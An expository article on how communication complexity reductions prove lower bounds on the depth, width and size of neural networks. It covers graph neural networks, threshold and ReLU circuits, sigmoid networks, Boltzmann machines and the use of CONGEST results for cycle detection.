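# Communication complexity reductions as a method for proving size and depth lower bounds on neural networks

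## How a communication problem becomes a bound on a network

Communication complexity studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each holds only part of the input. Andrew Yao founded this branch of theoretical computer science in 1979. Researchers in other fields, including the theory of neural networks, use it mostly to prove impossibility results. Neural networks are layered functions with adjustable weights.

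A lower bound on a network is a theorem that no network under a certain size can perform a given task, whatever values its weights take. Such theorems matter because the better-known results establish what networks can compute rather than what they cannot. For example, Loukas (2019) showed in *What graph neural networks cannot learn* that a graph neural network can compute whatever a Turing machine can if it has enough layers, the layers are wide and expressive enough, and each node can be distinguished from the others. This result does not establish how deep or wide the network must be.

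A reduction links communication complexity to neural networks by showing that anything that solves task T would also solve task S, so T is at least as hard as S. Here T is the network's task, and S is a problem that two people solve by exchanging bits. If a small network could do T, the two people could each run half of it and solve S while exchanging very few bits. If a theorem shows that S requires more bits than that, the small network can't exist.

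### Two people and a protocol

The two people are traditionally called Alice and Bob. Alice holds a string x of m bits, Bob holds a string y of m bits, and they want to compute some function f(x, y). They cooperate fully and agree on a procedure, called the protocol, before they see their strings. *Infinite Communication Complexity and KW Games* (2026) gives the usual formal definition, in which a protocol is a finite binary tree. Each inner node belongs to Alice or Bob and has a function that maps that person's string to 0 or 1, which is the bit the person sends. The bit determines which branch they follow, and each leaf is labeled with an output. The transcript is the sequence of bits they send on the way down.

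The height of a protocol's tree is the number of bits Alice and Bob exchange in the worst case. The communication complexity of f is the smallest height among protocols that compute f. It is at most m + 1, because Alice can send her whole string and Bob can reply with the answer.

Three functions come up again and again:

- The equality problem is to decide whether x and y are identical.
- Set disjointness is to decide whether x and y have a 1 in no common position. If each string marks a subset of m items, this means deciding whether the subsets have no item in common.
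- Inner product modulo 2 is to decide whether the number of positions where both strings have a 1 is odd or even.

### What equality costs

For a deterministic protocol, equality needs at least m bits. The proof takes a paragraph.

Suppose a protocol always decides equality correctly and never uses more than m − 1 bits. Its tree has at most 2^(m−1) leaves, so it has at most 2^(m−1) possible transcripts. There are 2^m pairs of the form (x, x), so there must be two different strings x and y for which (x, x) and (y, y) produce the same transcript. If Alice gets x and Bob gets y, each of Alice's bits depends only on x and the bits sent so far, so she sends what she would send on (x, x). Likewise, Bob sends what he would send on (y, y). Since those two runs have the same transcript, the run on (x, y) has it too and ends in the same leaf. The protocol therefore outputs "equal" for two different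 strings, which contradicts the assumption that it is always correct.

The argument also works if only Bob has to output the answer. He holds y and sees the transcript of (y, y), so he still answers "equal". *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (Roughgarden, 2015) adds that the problem takes exactly m + 1 bits when the answer counts as part of the conversation, since the tree then needs at least one more leaf for "not equal". The naive protocol is therefore exactly optimal.

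Equality takes only a constant number of bits if the parties share randomness and accept a small, fixed chance of error. Let them share a random string r of m bits, which doesn't count as communication. Alice sends one bit, the inner product of x and r modulo 2, and Bob compares it with the inner product of y and r modulo 2. If x = y, the two bits always match. If x ≠ y, pick a position where they differ and fix every bit of r except the one in that position. Changing the remaining bit flips exactly one of the two inner products, so they match for exactly one of its two values. The test therefore misses the difference with probability one half. Twenty independent tests all miss it with probability below one in a million, however long the strings are.

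If Alice and Bob each toss their own coins instead, they need more communication, but only order log m bits. This follows from Newman's theorem, a general result that Roughgarden proves. The parties agree in advance on a list of random strings, with the number of strings proportional to m, such that for every pair (x, y) at least 60% of the strings lead to the right answer. A probability calculation shows that such a list exists. Alice then picks a string from the list at random and sends its position, which takes about log m bits. A matching lower bound shows that every private-coin protocol needs at least order log m bits.

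Requiring zero error removes the advantage of randomness. If no outcome of the coins ever produces a wrong answer, the parties can fix one outcome beforehand and get a deterministic protocol that sends no more bits in the worst case. *How Hard Is It for Message-Passing GNNs to Simulate One Step* (Cui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same observation about networks with random parameters. If such a network is correct for every seed, it yields a deterministic network of the same size.

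### Disjointness and inner product

Set disjointness also requires at least m bits of deterministic communication, by nearly the same proof. The pairs (x, x) are replaced by the pairs consisting of a subset S and its complement. There are 2^m such pairs, and the two sets in each are disjoint. If S and T are different sets, then either S overlaps the complement of T or T overlaps the complement of S. A protocol that exchanged the same messages on both pairs would therefore give a wrong answer on at least one of the pairs formed by swapping partners.

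Unlike equality, disjointness remains hard with randomness: Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that it needs a number of bits proportional to m even when the parties may err with constant probability. Razborov gave a simpler proof the same year. The hard part is finding inputs that are difficult on average. Uniformly random strings don't work because two of them are disjoint with probability (3/4)^m, which is less than one in a trillion for 100-bit strings, so the parties can answer "not disjoint" without communicating. Razborov's inputs have m/4 ones in each string. A quarter of the time the two strings share a one in exactly one position, and otherwise they are disjoint. The parties must determine whether that shared position exists, and no short summary of x settles this for every y that Bob might hold. Roughgarden calls the disjointness bound the one theorem to remember from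 the field, and its use in lower bounds for algorithms supports that view.

Inner product modulo 2 is at least as hard. *Going deep, reaching further* (2026), a paper on neural networks called Boltzmann machines, states that the communication complexity of inner product is as large as that of any function, even in a version of the game with more than two players. With two players, the communication required stays linear in the input length even if the protocol is allowed bounded error.

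| Problem | Deterministic or zero-error | Bounded error, private coins | Bounded error, shared coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | order m | order log m | constant |
| Set disjointness | order m | order m | order m |
| Inner product modulo 2 | order m | order m | order m |

The choice of communication problem therefore determines which networks a bound applies to. A reduction from equality constrains networks that must always be correct, but it gives only a very weak bound for networks that may occasionally err. Bounds for those networks require a reduction from disjointness or inner product.

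### Networks that pass messages

The method is easiest to see on a message-passing graph neural network. Its input is a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs of them, and the nodes of the network are the nodes of the input graph. Chemists, for example, use such networks on molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Every node starts with some numbers, its initial state. In each layer every node sends a message to each of its neighbours and then computes a new state from its old one and the messages that arrive. Cui and colleagues write the rule for a node u like this:

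new state of u = UPD( old state of u, {{ MSG(old state of v) : v a neighbour of u }} )

MSG turns a state into a message, and UPD combines its inputs into a new state. The double braces mark a multiset, so the order of the neighbours doesn't matter but repetitions count.

The depth d is the number of layers, the width w is the number of coordinates in a message, and the precision p is the number of bits per coordinate. In each direction, an edge can carry at most wp bits per layer, which is its bandwidth, and at most dwp bits over the whole computation. Definitions of width differ, which matters when comparing theorems. Loukas uses w for the number of coordinates in a node's state, whereas Cui and colleagues count only the coordinates sent along an edge and let the state be arbitrarily large. The two numbers are equal in many standard architectures.

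Distributed computing researchers studied a close relative of this model, called CONGEST, long before graph networks existed. In CONGEST, machines at the nodes of a network exchange short messages, typically of order log n bits for n machines, in synchronous rounds, which correspond to the layers of a graph network. Loukas's contribution was largely to notice how closely the two models match and to apply the known impossibility results for CONGEST to graph networks.

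### The method in four steps

1. Encode the two strings in one input. Choose a communication problem f of known cost and construct, for every pair (x, y), an input on which the correct answer to the network's task reveals f(x, y). These specially built inputs form the hard family.
2. Split the network between the parties. Alice takes some of the nodes and Bob takes the rest, in such a way that only Alice's part depends on x and only Bob's part depends on y. The edges that join her part to his form the cut.
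3. Count the bits that cross the cut while the two of them run the network.
4. Compare that count with the known cost of f.

Abboud, Censor-Hillel and colleagues (2019) state the conditions on the hard family for the CONGEST model in *Smaller Cuts, Higher Lower Bounds*. The string x may influence only edges (or edge weights) between two of Alice's nodes, y may influence only those between two of Bob's, and the graph must have the property in question exactly when f(x, y) is true. The cut between the two sets of nodes must be the same for all inputs. Designing a graph that meets these conditions is the hard part. Once the graph exists, the rest of the argument is routine.

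Alice and Bob can simulate the network layer by layer. Alice can compute the initial state of every node on her side, since none of these states depends on y. Once she has her nodes' states after some layer, she needs the messages that reach those nodes to compute the next layer. She computes the messages from her own nodes herself, and Bob sends her the ones that cross the cut from his nodes. She does the same for him. When they reach the last layer, they have exchanged only the messages that the network would have sent across the cut.

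The reduction assumes that Alice and Bob both know the network's parameters before they start, so the parameters must be fixed before the input appears. Such a network is called oblivious. If the weights could depend on the particular pair (x, y), they could encode information that neither party has, and the communication count would be meaningless.

In one layer each cut edge carries at most wp bits in each direction, so at most 2 · wp · |cut| bits cross, where |cut| is the number of edges in the cut. Over d layers that makes 2 · d · wp · |cut|. At the end the parties may need a few more bits, say r, to turn the network's output into the value of f. Together these bits are a complete protocol for f, so they can't number fewer than the communication complexity of f, written CC(f):

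2 · d · wp · |cut| + r ≥ CC(f)

Solving for the depth gives d ≥ (CC(f) − r) / (2 · wp · |cut|). Abboud and colleagues use the same inequality, with log n in place of wp and without the constants. The bound is strongest when the string is long and the cut is small, but these are hard to achieve together, because a graph that encodes many bits tends to need many edges between its halves to compare them.

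The term r usually weakens the bound very little. If the answer appears at one of Alice's nodes, she can read it without further communication. If it depends on whether a node on Alice's side and a node on Bob's side get the same one of C possible labels, one party has to send its label, which takes about log C bits. Cui and colleagues therefore assume that log C is small compared with the length of the strings. A final step that pools the states of all the nodes can make r larger. If it only adds up the states, each party can send one partial sum. If it can apply any function to all the states, information can bypass the graph, and the parties may need to exchange every state. Loukas's bounds on depth and width are for networks without such a pooling step.

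### A worked case

Suppose a network must always decide correctly whether two 1,000-bit strings, x and y, are equal. Its graph has two halves joined by a single edge, with x in one half and y in the other. Each message has four 16-bit coordinates, so the edge carries 64 bits each way per layer. The answer appears at some node.

Each layer moves at most 128 bits across the edge. Seven layers move at most 896 bits, fewer than the 1,000 required, so the network needs at least eight layers.

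This bound is only one layer too low. Suppose each half is a single node that holds its entire string. In eight layers the nodes can swap 500 bits each way, the beginning of x for the end of y, so that each node checks one half of the comparison. In a ninth layer, one node sends its one-bit verdict to the other. Eight layers are not enough because, if the answer appears at Alice's node, whatever she sends in the last layer cannot affect it. That leaves 15 × 64 = 960 bits, which is too few. The general inequality is one layer too low here because it counts that last message.

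The inequality gives no useful bound when the string is short relative to the bandwidth. Messages of 256 coordinates at 32 bits give a bandwidth of 8,192 bits, so a 1,000-bit string crosses in one layer. A useful bound at realistic widths requires encoding much longer strings in the graph. A graph on 5,000 numbered nodes can encode about 12.5 million bits, one for each possible edge. If two halves of that size are joined by one edge and the task is to decide whether their edge patterns are identical, a network with this bandwidth still needs at least 763 layers. Abboud and colleagues proved a theorem of this type for a task they call identical subgraph detection. On n machines, a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of n² rounds, while a randomised algorithm needs only about as many rounds as the graph's diameter, the largest distance between two nodes. This is the gap between the first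 and last columns of the equality row in the table above.

### Why unlimited computation makes the bound stronger

Alice and Bob can each do unlimited private computation, because the functions at the nodes of a protocol tree are arbitrary. Either may solve problems that would take a computer longer than the age of the universe, or even evaluate uncomputable functions, and only the bits they send are counted. This looks like a defect in a model of real networks, whose nodes run small, ordinary computations.

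The theorem that equality requires m bits of communication holds even when the parties have unlimited computing power, so it also holds for the weaker parties that come from real networks. Loukas applies the same reasoning to layers. A task that is impossible when each layer may compute any function is also impossible when each layer is a small stack of matrix multiplications. Changing the activation function, adding hidden units inside UPD or giving each node more memory therefore doesn't help. Better training doesn't help either, because training only selects among networks of a given shape, and the bound holds for all of them. Loukas also allows nodes to have unique identifiers, so the bound covers the many practical networks that lack them.

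This advantage becomes a weakness when the goal is to show that a small network exists. A protocol that uses little communication does not imply a small network for the same task, since the protocol may rely on local computation that no reasonable layer could carry out. Roughgarden warns readers to ask what the point is of any upper bound in this model, and Cui and colleagues list the large local memory and powerful local functions in their own constructions among the limitations of their work. For the same reason, the method can't detect difficulty in the computation itself, so a task that requires enormous computation but hardly any communication gets a bound close to zero.

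The bounds are also worst-case, meaning that any network that is too small fails on some input in the hard family. They don't establish how often such inputs occur in practice, and Loukas and Cui et al. both list bounds for typical graphs as an open problem.

The argument also works for networks that read a sequence instead of a graph, as *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) shows. A recurrent network processes symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory, so if Alice has the beginning of the sequence and Bob has the rest, Alice only needs to send Bob the memory after her last symbol. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to split between two people because in every layer each position can draw on every other. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*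 (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a Transformer's layers as rounds of communication and the size of its internal vectors as bandwidth. This analogy is helpful, but it yields a theorem only once someone has shown how two people could run a layer together without sending each other everything they hold.

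## Feedforward networks and the inner product function

In a feedforward network, data flow from the inputs through layers of neurons to an output. Any neuron may read every input, so there is no place to cut the network where only a few connections cross. The oldest form of the method instead gives half of the input bits to Alice and half to Bob. Both know every weight, and they compute each neuron's output together, one neuron at a time.

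Noam Nisan made this argument in 1993 for threshold circuits. A threshold gate outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. A threshold circuit is a feedforward network of these gates that takes bits as input, and its size s is the number of gates. Let n be the total number of input bits, so that Alice and Bob each hold m = n/2 bits.

### Evaluating one gate

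Alice adds up the weighted inputs she holds to get a number a. Bob adds up his and subtracts the total from the threshold to get a number b. The gate outputs 1 exactly when a > b, so the parties only have to find out whose number is larger.

The weights can be arbitrary real numbers, but every threshold gate on n bits computes the same function as some gate with integer weights of O(n log n) bits. So a and b can be long enough that sending either one in full could take more bits than sending Alice's whole input.

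With randomness, the parties can compare a and b using little communication. The larger number is the one with a 1 at the highest binary digit where a and b differ, and the parties can find that digit by binary search. They use the randomised equality test, which takes a constant number of bits, to check whether the upper halves of the two numbers are equal. If the halves are equal, they continue in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. They find the digit after order log n tests.

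Each test has a small chance of error, and one wrong gate can make later gates wrong, so the chance of error per gate must be well below 1/s. Repeating every test until it is that reliable would take order log² n bits per gate. Nisan's protocol goes back a step when a later test exposes an earlier mistake, so it uses only order log n bits per gate as long as s is at most n.

Once both parties know a gate's output, they can treat it as a constant in the sums of later gates. They can therefore evaluate a circuit of s gates using order s log n bits of communication. Inner product modulo 2 requires order n bits even with bounded error, so s must be Ω(n/log n). This bound doesn't depend on the circuit's depth or the size of its weights, and the same argument gives the same bound for disjointness.

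### Why equality gives no bound here

Three threshold gates can decide whether two m-bit strings x and y are equal, for any m. Position i gets the weight 2^(i−1), so the strings are compared as binary numbers. One gate checks whether x ≥ y, another checks whether y ≥ x, and an output gate checks that both hold. The largest weight is 2^(m−1).

The reduction fails with weights this large. A deterministic protocol may need order m bits for a single gate, so the m-bit requirement for equality does not rule out any network. The randomised protocol needs only order log n bits per gate, but randomised equality also needs very few bits.

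Equality does give a bound if the weights are small. For 1,024-bit strings and integer weights between −512 and 512, Alice's partial sum takes at most 524,289 values. She can send it exactly in 20 bits, and Bob replies with the gate's output, so each gate takes 21 bits of communication and the circuit needs at least 49 gates. A circuit with 207 gates is enough. It splits the strings into 103 blocks of at most ten bits, compares each block with two gates, and combines the results with one more. In general, equality on m-bit strings takes on the order of m/log m gates when the weights are at most polynomial in m.

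### From threshold gates to ReLU networks

Neurons in most modern networks can output real numbers, not just bits. A ReLU neuron outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and Alice and Bob would have to exchange too many bits to share that number to full precision. Vardi, Reichman and colleagues (2021), in *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks*, noticed that it is enough for both to know which neurons have positive sums.

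Suppose the first layer contains h₁ = max(0, 5x₁ − 3y₁ + 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2y₂ − 4x₁), and the next layer contains g = max(0, 2h₁ − h₂ − 6). Alice and Bob run Nisan's protocol on each first-layer neuron and learn, say, that h₁ is positive and h₂ is zero. They can delete h₂ and replace h₁ with 5x₁ − 3y₁ + 1, so the sum inside g becomes 10x₁ − 6y₁ − 4. Alice knows 10x₁ and Bob knows 6y₁ + 4, so they can run another comparison to find out whether g is on. The same substitution works in every layer, because a network of ReLU neurons is linear in its inputs once the on/off pattern is fixed.

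Each neuron again requires order log n bits. If the activation function has k linear pieces, the parties find the right piece by binary search, using about log k comparisons per neuron. Vardi and colleagues state the resulting bounds as Ω(d/log d) for ReLU networks and Ω(d/(log d · log k)) for k-piece activations, where d is the input dimension, not the depth.

The factor log d can be removed for networks that must compute a function exactly. The proof uses a model that Jan Krajíček introduced in 1998, in which Alice and Bob each give a referee a real number in every round, and the referee announces whether Alice's is larger. The announcement counts as one bit, however long the numbers are. Simulating a ReLU neuron then takes one round, while inner product and disjointness still need a number of rounds proportional to d, so a network that computes either function exactly needs Ω(d) neurons.

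This bound for inner product is tight up to a constant factor, as the following network shows. For each position, one neuron max(0, xᵢ + yᵢ − 1) outputs 1 when both strings have a 1 there and 0 otherwise. The network then determines whether the sum t of these outputs is odd by repeatedly folding its range in half. If t lies between 0 and 1,024, then |t − 512| lies between 0 and 512 and has the same parity as t. Ten such steps, with two ReLU neurons each, are enough. For two 1,024-bit strings, the network therefore has 1,024 + 20 neurons and an output neuron.

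### Networks that are right only on average

Trained networks only approximate their targets, so a bound for exact computation has little bearing on them. Vardi and colleagues therefore also prove that a ReLU network still needs Ω(d/log d) neurons to approximate inner product with an L2 error of at most 1/20 over uniformly random inputs. The L2 error is the square root of the average squared difference between network and target.

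An L2 error of 1/20 means an average squared error of at most 1/400. The network can be off by 1/2 or more on at most 1% of inputs, so rounding its output gives the right bit on at least 99%. That isn't yet a protocol, because Alice and Bob may hold one of the bad inputs. To avoid this, they use shared randomness to draw two random strings x′ and y′ and apply the identity

IP(x, y) = IP(x + x′, y + y′) + IP(x + x′, y′) + IP(x′, y + y′) + IP(x′, y′) (mod 2),

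in which the strings are added bit by bit modulo 2. Expanding the right-hand side makes every term cancel except IP(x, y). Each of the four pairs on the right is uniformly random by itself, so the network gets all four right with probability at least 96%. The parties evaluate the network four times by the gate-by-gate protocol and add the answers.

Few functions allow this conversion from average case to worst case. Disjointness doesn't, because a network that always outputs "not disjoint" is right on almost all uniformly random inputs.

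Vardi and colleagues also transfer the result to real-valued inputs. They construct a function on [0,1]^d that is easy to compute and doesn't change too steeply. Networks of size O(d) can approximate it, but networks much smaller than d/log d can't. Proving a lower bound above order d log² d for functions of this kind would be hard by any method, because it would give a polynomial-time function that no linear-size threshold circuit computes, and finding one was a longstanding open problem when they wrote.

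### Where smooth neurons escape

The substitution trick requires a piecewise linear activation function. A sigmoid neuron outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a weighted sum z, which is not linear on any interval, so the trick does not apply. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the linear bound is false for sigmoid networks, since they can compute inner product with order √(n log n) gates.

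The construction packs many bits into one number. For example, x = (1, 0, 1) and y = (1, 1, 1) become the decimal numbers 101 and 111, with the digits of one string reversed. Their product is 11,211, and its middle digit, 2, is the number of positions where both strings have a 1. Four sigmoid gates can approximate a multiplication because the sigmoid function is curved. The network cuts the strings into about √(n log n) blocks, multiplies each pair of blocks, adds the products, and uses about √(n log n) more gates to read out the binary digit that gives the parity.

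This takes extremely precise arithmetic, with unrestricted weights, an output that may be arbitrarily close to the decision threshold, and depth that grows with n. If the weights are at most polynomial in n and the output keeps a noticeable distance from the threshold, a threshold circuit of the same depth can simulate the sigmoid network with only polynomially more gates. For unrestricted sigmoid networks of arbitrary depth, the best lower bound in late 2026 was about n^(1/4), for looking up one bit at a given address, and its proof doesn't use communication.

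### Exponential bounds at depth two

The gate-by-gate protocol cannot prove more than a linear bound, because Alice can always send her entire input. Proving an exponential bound requires a protocol whose communication grows with log s instead of s. Such protocols exist for circuits with one hidden layer if one of the two layers has small weights.

Suppose first that the output gate takes the majority of s first-layer gates, where s is odd, and that the first-layer weights are arbitrary. Alice and Bob pick one first-layer gate at random, evaluate it with Nisan's protocol and answer with its output. More than half of the gates output the correct answer, so Alice and Bob are right with probability at least 1/2 + 1/(2s), minus the protocol's small error probability. They exchange O(log n + log s) bits.

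The protocol does barely better than a coin toss, so its complexity should be measured in a model that accounts for small advantages. In the PP model, named after a complexity class, a protocol's complexity is the number of bits exchanged plus the logarithm of one over the advantage. The protocol's complexity is of order log n + log s in this model too. Inner product has complexity of order n, because a protocol that exchanges c bits beats guessing by at most about 2^(c − m/2). Hence s is at least 2^Ω(n). According to *New algorithms and lower bounds for circuits with linear threshold gates* (Williams, 2014), Hajnal and co-authors had already proved such a bound when both layers are majority gates, and Nisan extended it to arbitrary weights in the first layer.

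In 2001, Forster and co-authors handled the opposite case, in which the output gate has arbitrary weights and the first layer has small ones. Alice picks a first-layer gate with probability proportional to the size of its weight in the output gate, then sends its index and her exact partial sum. Bob finishes evaluating the gate and answers according to the sign of its weight. The parties are still right more than half the time, but their advantage can be exponentially small, which would make the PP cost very large. Chen (2018), in *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits*, identifies UPP, or unbounded error, as the model that fits this case. In UPP, the parties must use private coins, any success probability above 1/2 is enough, and only the number of bits sent matters. Forster proved that inner product needs order n bits even in this model, so the circuit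 again needs 2^Ω(n) gates.

With a third layer, a network can compute the inner product function on two m-bit strings using only 2m + 1 gates with small weights. The first layer has m gates that find the positions where both strings have a 1. The second layer has m gates that check whether there are at least 1, 2, 3 and so on up to m such positions. The output gate adds those results with alternating signs.

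### Unrestricted depth two in 2026

When both layers may have large weights, neither protocol works. Evaluating a first-layer gate with little communication requires randomness, which introduces a chance of error that can outweigh an exponentially small advantage in the output gate. Chen constructs a protocol for these circuits that uses O(log s) communication, but in a stronger model, RP·UPP, that combines the two kinds of randomness. A strong enough lower bound in that model would settle the question, but none was known. Williams mentions another approach, due to Hansen and Podolskii, that uses an unbounded-error game with three parties.

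Lower bounds on unbounded-error communication usually rely on sign rank, the smallest rank of a real matrix whose entries have the same signs as the function's table. *Weights at the Bottom Matter When the Top is Heavy* gives a function with large sign rank that unrestricted depth-two circuits compute with linear size. Large sign rank alone is therefore not enough to prove that a function needs large circuits of this kind.

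The current records come from other methods. *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (Chen, Tal and Wang, March 2026) proves that for every ε > 0 some function needs n^(2.5−ε) gates in a depth-2 threshold circuit, the first progress past about n² in a decade. The proof uses Williams's algorithmic method, which turns a faster algorithm for analysing circuits into a lower bound on those circuits. The algorithm here estimates how often the exclusive-or of two such circuits outputs 1, somewhat faster than trying every input. The hard function is in E^NP, the problems solvable in exponential time with an NP oracle, and is much less concrete than inner product.

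*Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM∘THR and THR∘THR* (Nag, September 2026) built on their framework to show that a function in the same class needs n³ wires, up to logarithmic factors, even for circuits that agree with it on only slightly more than half of all inputs. Nag has since raised the wire exponent to 3.5, which also gives a lower bound of n^2.5 gates, up to logarithmic factors. For inner product, communication arguments still give unrestricted depth-two circuits only the linear lower bound that holds at every depth.

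### Boltzmann machines and more than two parties

The depth-two argument also applies to Boltzmann machines, which define a probability distribution instead of computing an output. Each unit randomly takes the value +1 or −1. An energy function assigns a number to each joint setting of the units, and settings with lower energy are more probable. Visible units represent the data, and hidden units help shape the distribution. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, every interaction joins one visible unit to one hidden unit.

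The hidden units of a restricted Boltzmann machine don't interact, so when the visible units are fixed, the sign that minimizes the energy can be found for each hidden unit separately. That sign depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of the visible units, so each hidden unit behaves like a threshold gate. James Martens and co-authors used this connection in 2013 to prove that restricted Boltzmann machines can't efficiently represent inner product modulo 2.

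In October 2026, Tobias Reinhart and Gemma De les Coves extended the result in *Going deep, reaching further* to machines whose interactions involve up to k units. They require the machine's lowest energy, for each setting of the visible units, to equal the target function up to a constant. In a shallow machine, which has no interactions between hidden units, each hidden unit responds to the sign of a polynomial of degree at most k − 1 in the visible units.

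Such polynomials call for more than two parties, because a product of two visible units may combine one of Alice's bits with one of Bob's. In the number-on-forehead model, there are k parties and k strings, and each party sees every string except its own. A product of at most k − 1 bits involves at most k − 1 of the strings, so at least one party sees every bit in the product and can compute it alone. If the weights are bounded, the parties can then evaluate the polynomial by announcing short partial sums.

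The hard function is the k-party inner product, which computes whether the number of positions where all k strings have a 1 is odd or even. It needs a lot of communication even in this generous game, so shallow machines with k-unit interactions and bounded weights can't represent it efficiently. Shallow machines with (k+1)-unit interactions can, because a hidden unit may then interact with a product of k visible units, one from each string. Each increase in k therefore lets shallow machines represent more functions efficiently. These communication bounds assume only that the weights are bounded. Reinhart and De les Coves also separate shallow machines from deep ones, but that result assumes that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, doesn't collapse.

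## Finding cycles and computing the diameter with a graph neural network

Unlike a feedforward network, a graph neural network takes its connections from the input graph, so a proof can use a hard family of graphs with very few edges between Alice's half and Bob's. Researchers in distributed computing had already built many such graphs when Loukas applied their results to neural networks in 2019 (published in 2020). Until then, nearly all known limits of graph networks came from nodes that cannot distinguish one neighbour from another. Loukas's bounds on depth and width hold even if every node has its own identifier.

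### From CONGEST to networks

In the CONGEST model, n machines sit at the nodes of a connected graph, which is both their network and the problem's input. Each machine starts with only n and its own identifier, which has order log n bits. In each round, it sends at most b bits to each neighbour, receives its neighbours' messages and does any amount of computation. The complexity of an algorithm is the number of rounds it takes. An algorithm decides whether the graph contains a given pattern if at least one machine rejects when the pattern is present and all machines accept when it is not.

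CONGEST limits the size of messages, whereas Loukas's networks limit only the size of node states. A node's state has w coordinates of p bits each, where w is the width and p is of order log n. MSG, which computes the messages, may be any function of the two nodes' states, their identifiers and the attributes of the edge between them, so even a network with small states can send messages of any size.

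The proof avoids large messages by having the sender transmit its state and identifier, which take wp + log₂ n bits, instead of the output of MSG. The receiver already has its own state, its own identifier and the edge's attributes, so it can compute MSG. A network with d layers and width w therefore becomes a CONGEST algorithm with d rounds and messages of wp + log₂ n bits. Loukas's theorem is the contrapositive. If every CONGEST algorithm with b-bit messages needs at least d rounds for a problem, then every network of width at most (b − log₂ n)/p needs at least d layers. Since p is of order log n, that width is of order b/log n.

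The theorem works in only one direction, so a fast CONGEST algorithm doesn't imply a small network. A CONGEST machine can store every message it has received, whereas a node in Loukas's networks keeps only wp bits from one layer to the next.

The theorem is stronger because it covers networks with identifiers and arbitrarily powerful layers. Networks without identifiers are much weaker. If all nodes start in the same state, a network of any size can't distinguish a ring of eight nodes from two separate rings of four, because every node in both graphs has two neighbours. It therefore can't detect 4-cycles.

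Loukas also assumes that nodes have no random numbers, but this matters little for the bounds below that come from set disjointness, which stays hard even when randomized protocols are allowed a bounded error. The ban on a final pooling step is essential, because with an arbitrary pooling function, one layer whose width is proportional to the largest number of neighbours can solve any computable task. Each node collects the list of its neighbours, and the pooling step rebuilds the whole graph from these lists.

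### A graph for even cycles

A k-cycle is a ring of k nodes. Korhonen and Rybicki (2017), in *Deterministic subgraph detection in broadcast CONGEST*, gave a hard family for detecting k-cycles for every even k ≥ 6. Its size parameter is N, and the strings x and y have N² bits each.

1. Alice and Bob each take a complete bipartite graph, which has N nodes on the left, N on the right and all N² edges between the two sides. Both number their nodes from 1 to 2N in the same way.
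2. An edge joins each of Alice's nodes to Bob's node with the same number. These 2N edges are the cut.
3. Each bit of a string belongs to one bipartite edge. Each party keeps the edges whose bit is 1 and deletes the others.
4. Each party replaces every remaining bipartite edge with a path of k/2 − 1 edges.

If both strings have a 1 for the edge between nodes i and j, then Alice's path from i to j, Bob's path from j to i, and the two cut edges at i and j form a cycle of 2(k/2 − 1) + 2 = k edges.

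No other ring has length k. A ring inside one half uses at least four bipartite edges, so its length is at least 4(k/2 − 1) = 2k − 4, which is more than k when k is at least 6. A ring that crosses the cut twice has at least one path on each side. If it has three or more paths in total, it is longer than k. If it has exactly two, they join the same pair i and j, so both strings have a 1 in that position. A ring that crosses the cut four or more times has at least four paths and four cut edges, so its length is at least 2k.

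A k-cycle therefore exists exactly when the strings have a 1 in the same position, that is, when the sets intersect. In an appendix, Loukas mistakenly states that the cycle appears exactly when the sets are disjoint. The error doesn't affect the bound, because a protocol that decides whether the sets are disjoint also decides whether they intersect.

The graph has at most (k − 4)N² + 4N nodes, so N is of order √n. Disjointness on N² bits requires order N² bits of communication, and in each layer the 2N cut edges carry order N · w log n bits. The depth is therefore Ω(N/(w log n)), which gives

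dw = Ω(√n/log n).

This bound is weak at realistic sizes. For 6-cycles and N = 1,000, the graph has up to 2,004,000 nodes and the strings have a million bits. With width 10 and 21 bits for each coordinate and identifier, a cut edge carries 231 bits each way, so 924,000 bits cross the cut per layer. The theorem therefore requires only two layers, although a node needs three just to receive information from the far side of a 6-cycle. At the same width, the theorem does not require ten layers until the graph has about 250 million nodes.

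### Four-cycles and odd cycles

The construction fails for k = 4 because step 4 would replace each edge with a path of one edge, leaving the graph unchanged. Any two left nodes and two right nodes of a complete bipartite graph form a 4-cycle, so Alice's half could contain a 4-cycle regardless of Bob's string.

Andrew Drucker, Fabian Kuhn and Rotem Oshman had avoided this in 2014 by starting from a graph that has no 4-cycles. Such a graph on N nodes can have order N^(3/2) edges, but no more. Alice and Bob each take a copy of the graph and keep the edges whose bit in their own string is 1, and each node is joined to its counterpart in the other copy. A 4-cycle then appears exactly when both have kept the same edge. The strings have order N^(3/2) bits, the cut has N edges and the whole graph has 2N nodes, which again gives dw = Ω(√n/log n).

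Odd cycles give a stronger bound. A complete bipartite graph contains no odd cycles, so the parties can use all N² edges without lengthening them. To make the shared ring odd, they can replace the cut edges at left nodes with paths of k − 3 edges. The number of nodes is then proportional to N instead of N², which raises the bound to dw = Ω(n/log n) for every odd k ≥ 5. The method does not work for triangles, because two of a triangle's three nodes are always on the same side, and the party with those two nodes sees all three edges.

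The bound for 4-cycles is tight in CONGEST up to logarithmic factors. *Deterministic Even-Cycle Detection in Broadcast CONGEST* (Fraigniaud, Luce and colleagues, 2024) describes the matching algorithm, which is also due to Drucker and co-authors. The algorithm treats a node as heavy if it has more than √(2n) neighbours and as light otherwise.

- Every light node sends its neighbours the identifiers of its light neighbours, one per round. A node that receives the same identifier from two of them, other than its own, has found a 4-cycle.
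- A node with more than √(2n) heavy neighbours rejects at once. Its neighbours have more than 2n edges between them, so two of them must share a further neighbour, and that makes a 4-cycle.
- Every other node sends the identifiers of its heavy neighbours, of which there are at most √(2n), and the same check finds the remaining 4-cycles.

This takes order √n rounds, but the machines have to store long lists, so the algorithm doesn't give a network with dw near √n in Loukas's sense.

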